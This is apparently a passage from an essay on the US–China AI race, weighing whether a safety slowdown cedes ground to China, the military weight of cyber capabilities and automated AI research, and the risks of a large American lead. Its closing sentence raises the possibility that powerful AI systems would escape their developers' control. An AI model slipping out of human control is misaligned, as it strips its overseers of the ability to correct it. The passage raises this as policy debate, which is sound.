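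Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as accepting a lag of a year or two in models and trying to win by applying AI faster in manufacturing, robots and weapons. If so, a few months' delay at the frontier would have little effect on who wins. American companies could even use a slowdown to apply existing models, if the limit covered only research.

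Some capabilities, however, could matter immediately, without new factories. Bauschard himself gives the example of a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor counter. Cyberattacks need only computers, and the ability to carry them out is among those that have improved most in recent models.

The reply is stronger still if AI takes over AI research, because the capability gap would then be wider and the leader might have time to turn it into better weapons and industry. A year of clear military superiority could be enough to win a war, so the lead could be dangerous even if Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is right to question the belief that whoever first builds AGI wins a permanent advantage.

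But if models do confer that much power, a large American lead is dangerous too. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the United States secured a lasting advantage. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control systems powerful enough to overturn every other source of national strength.
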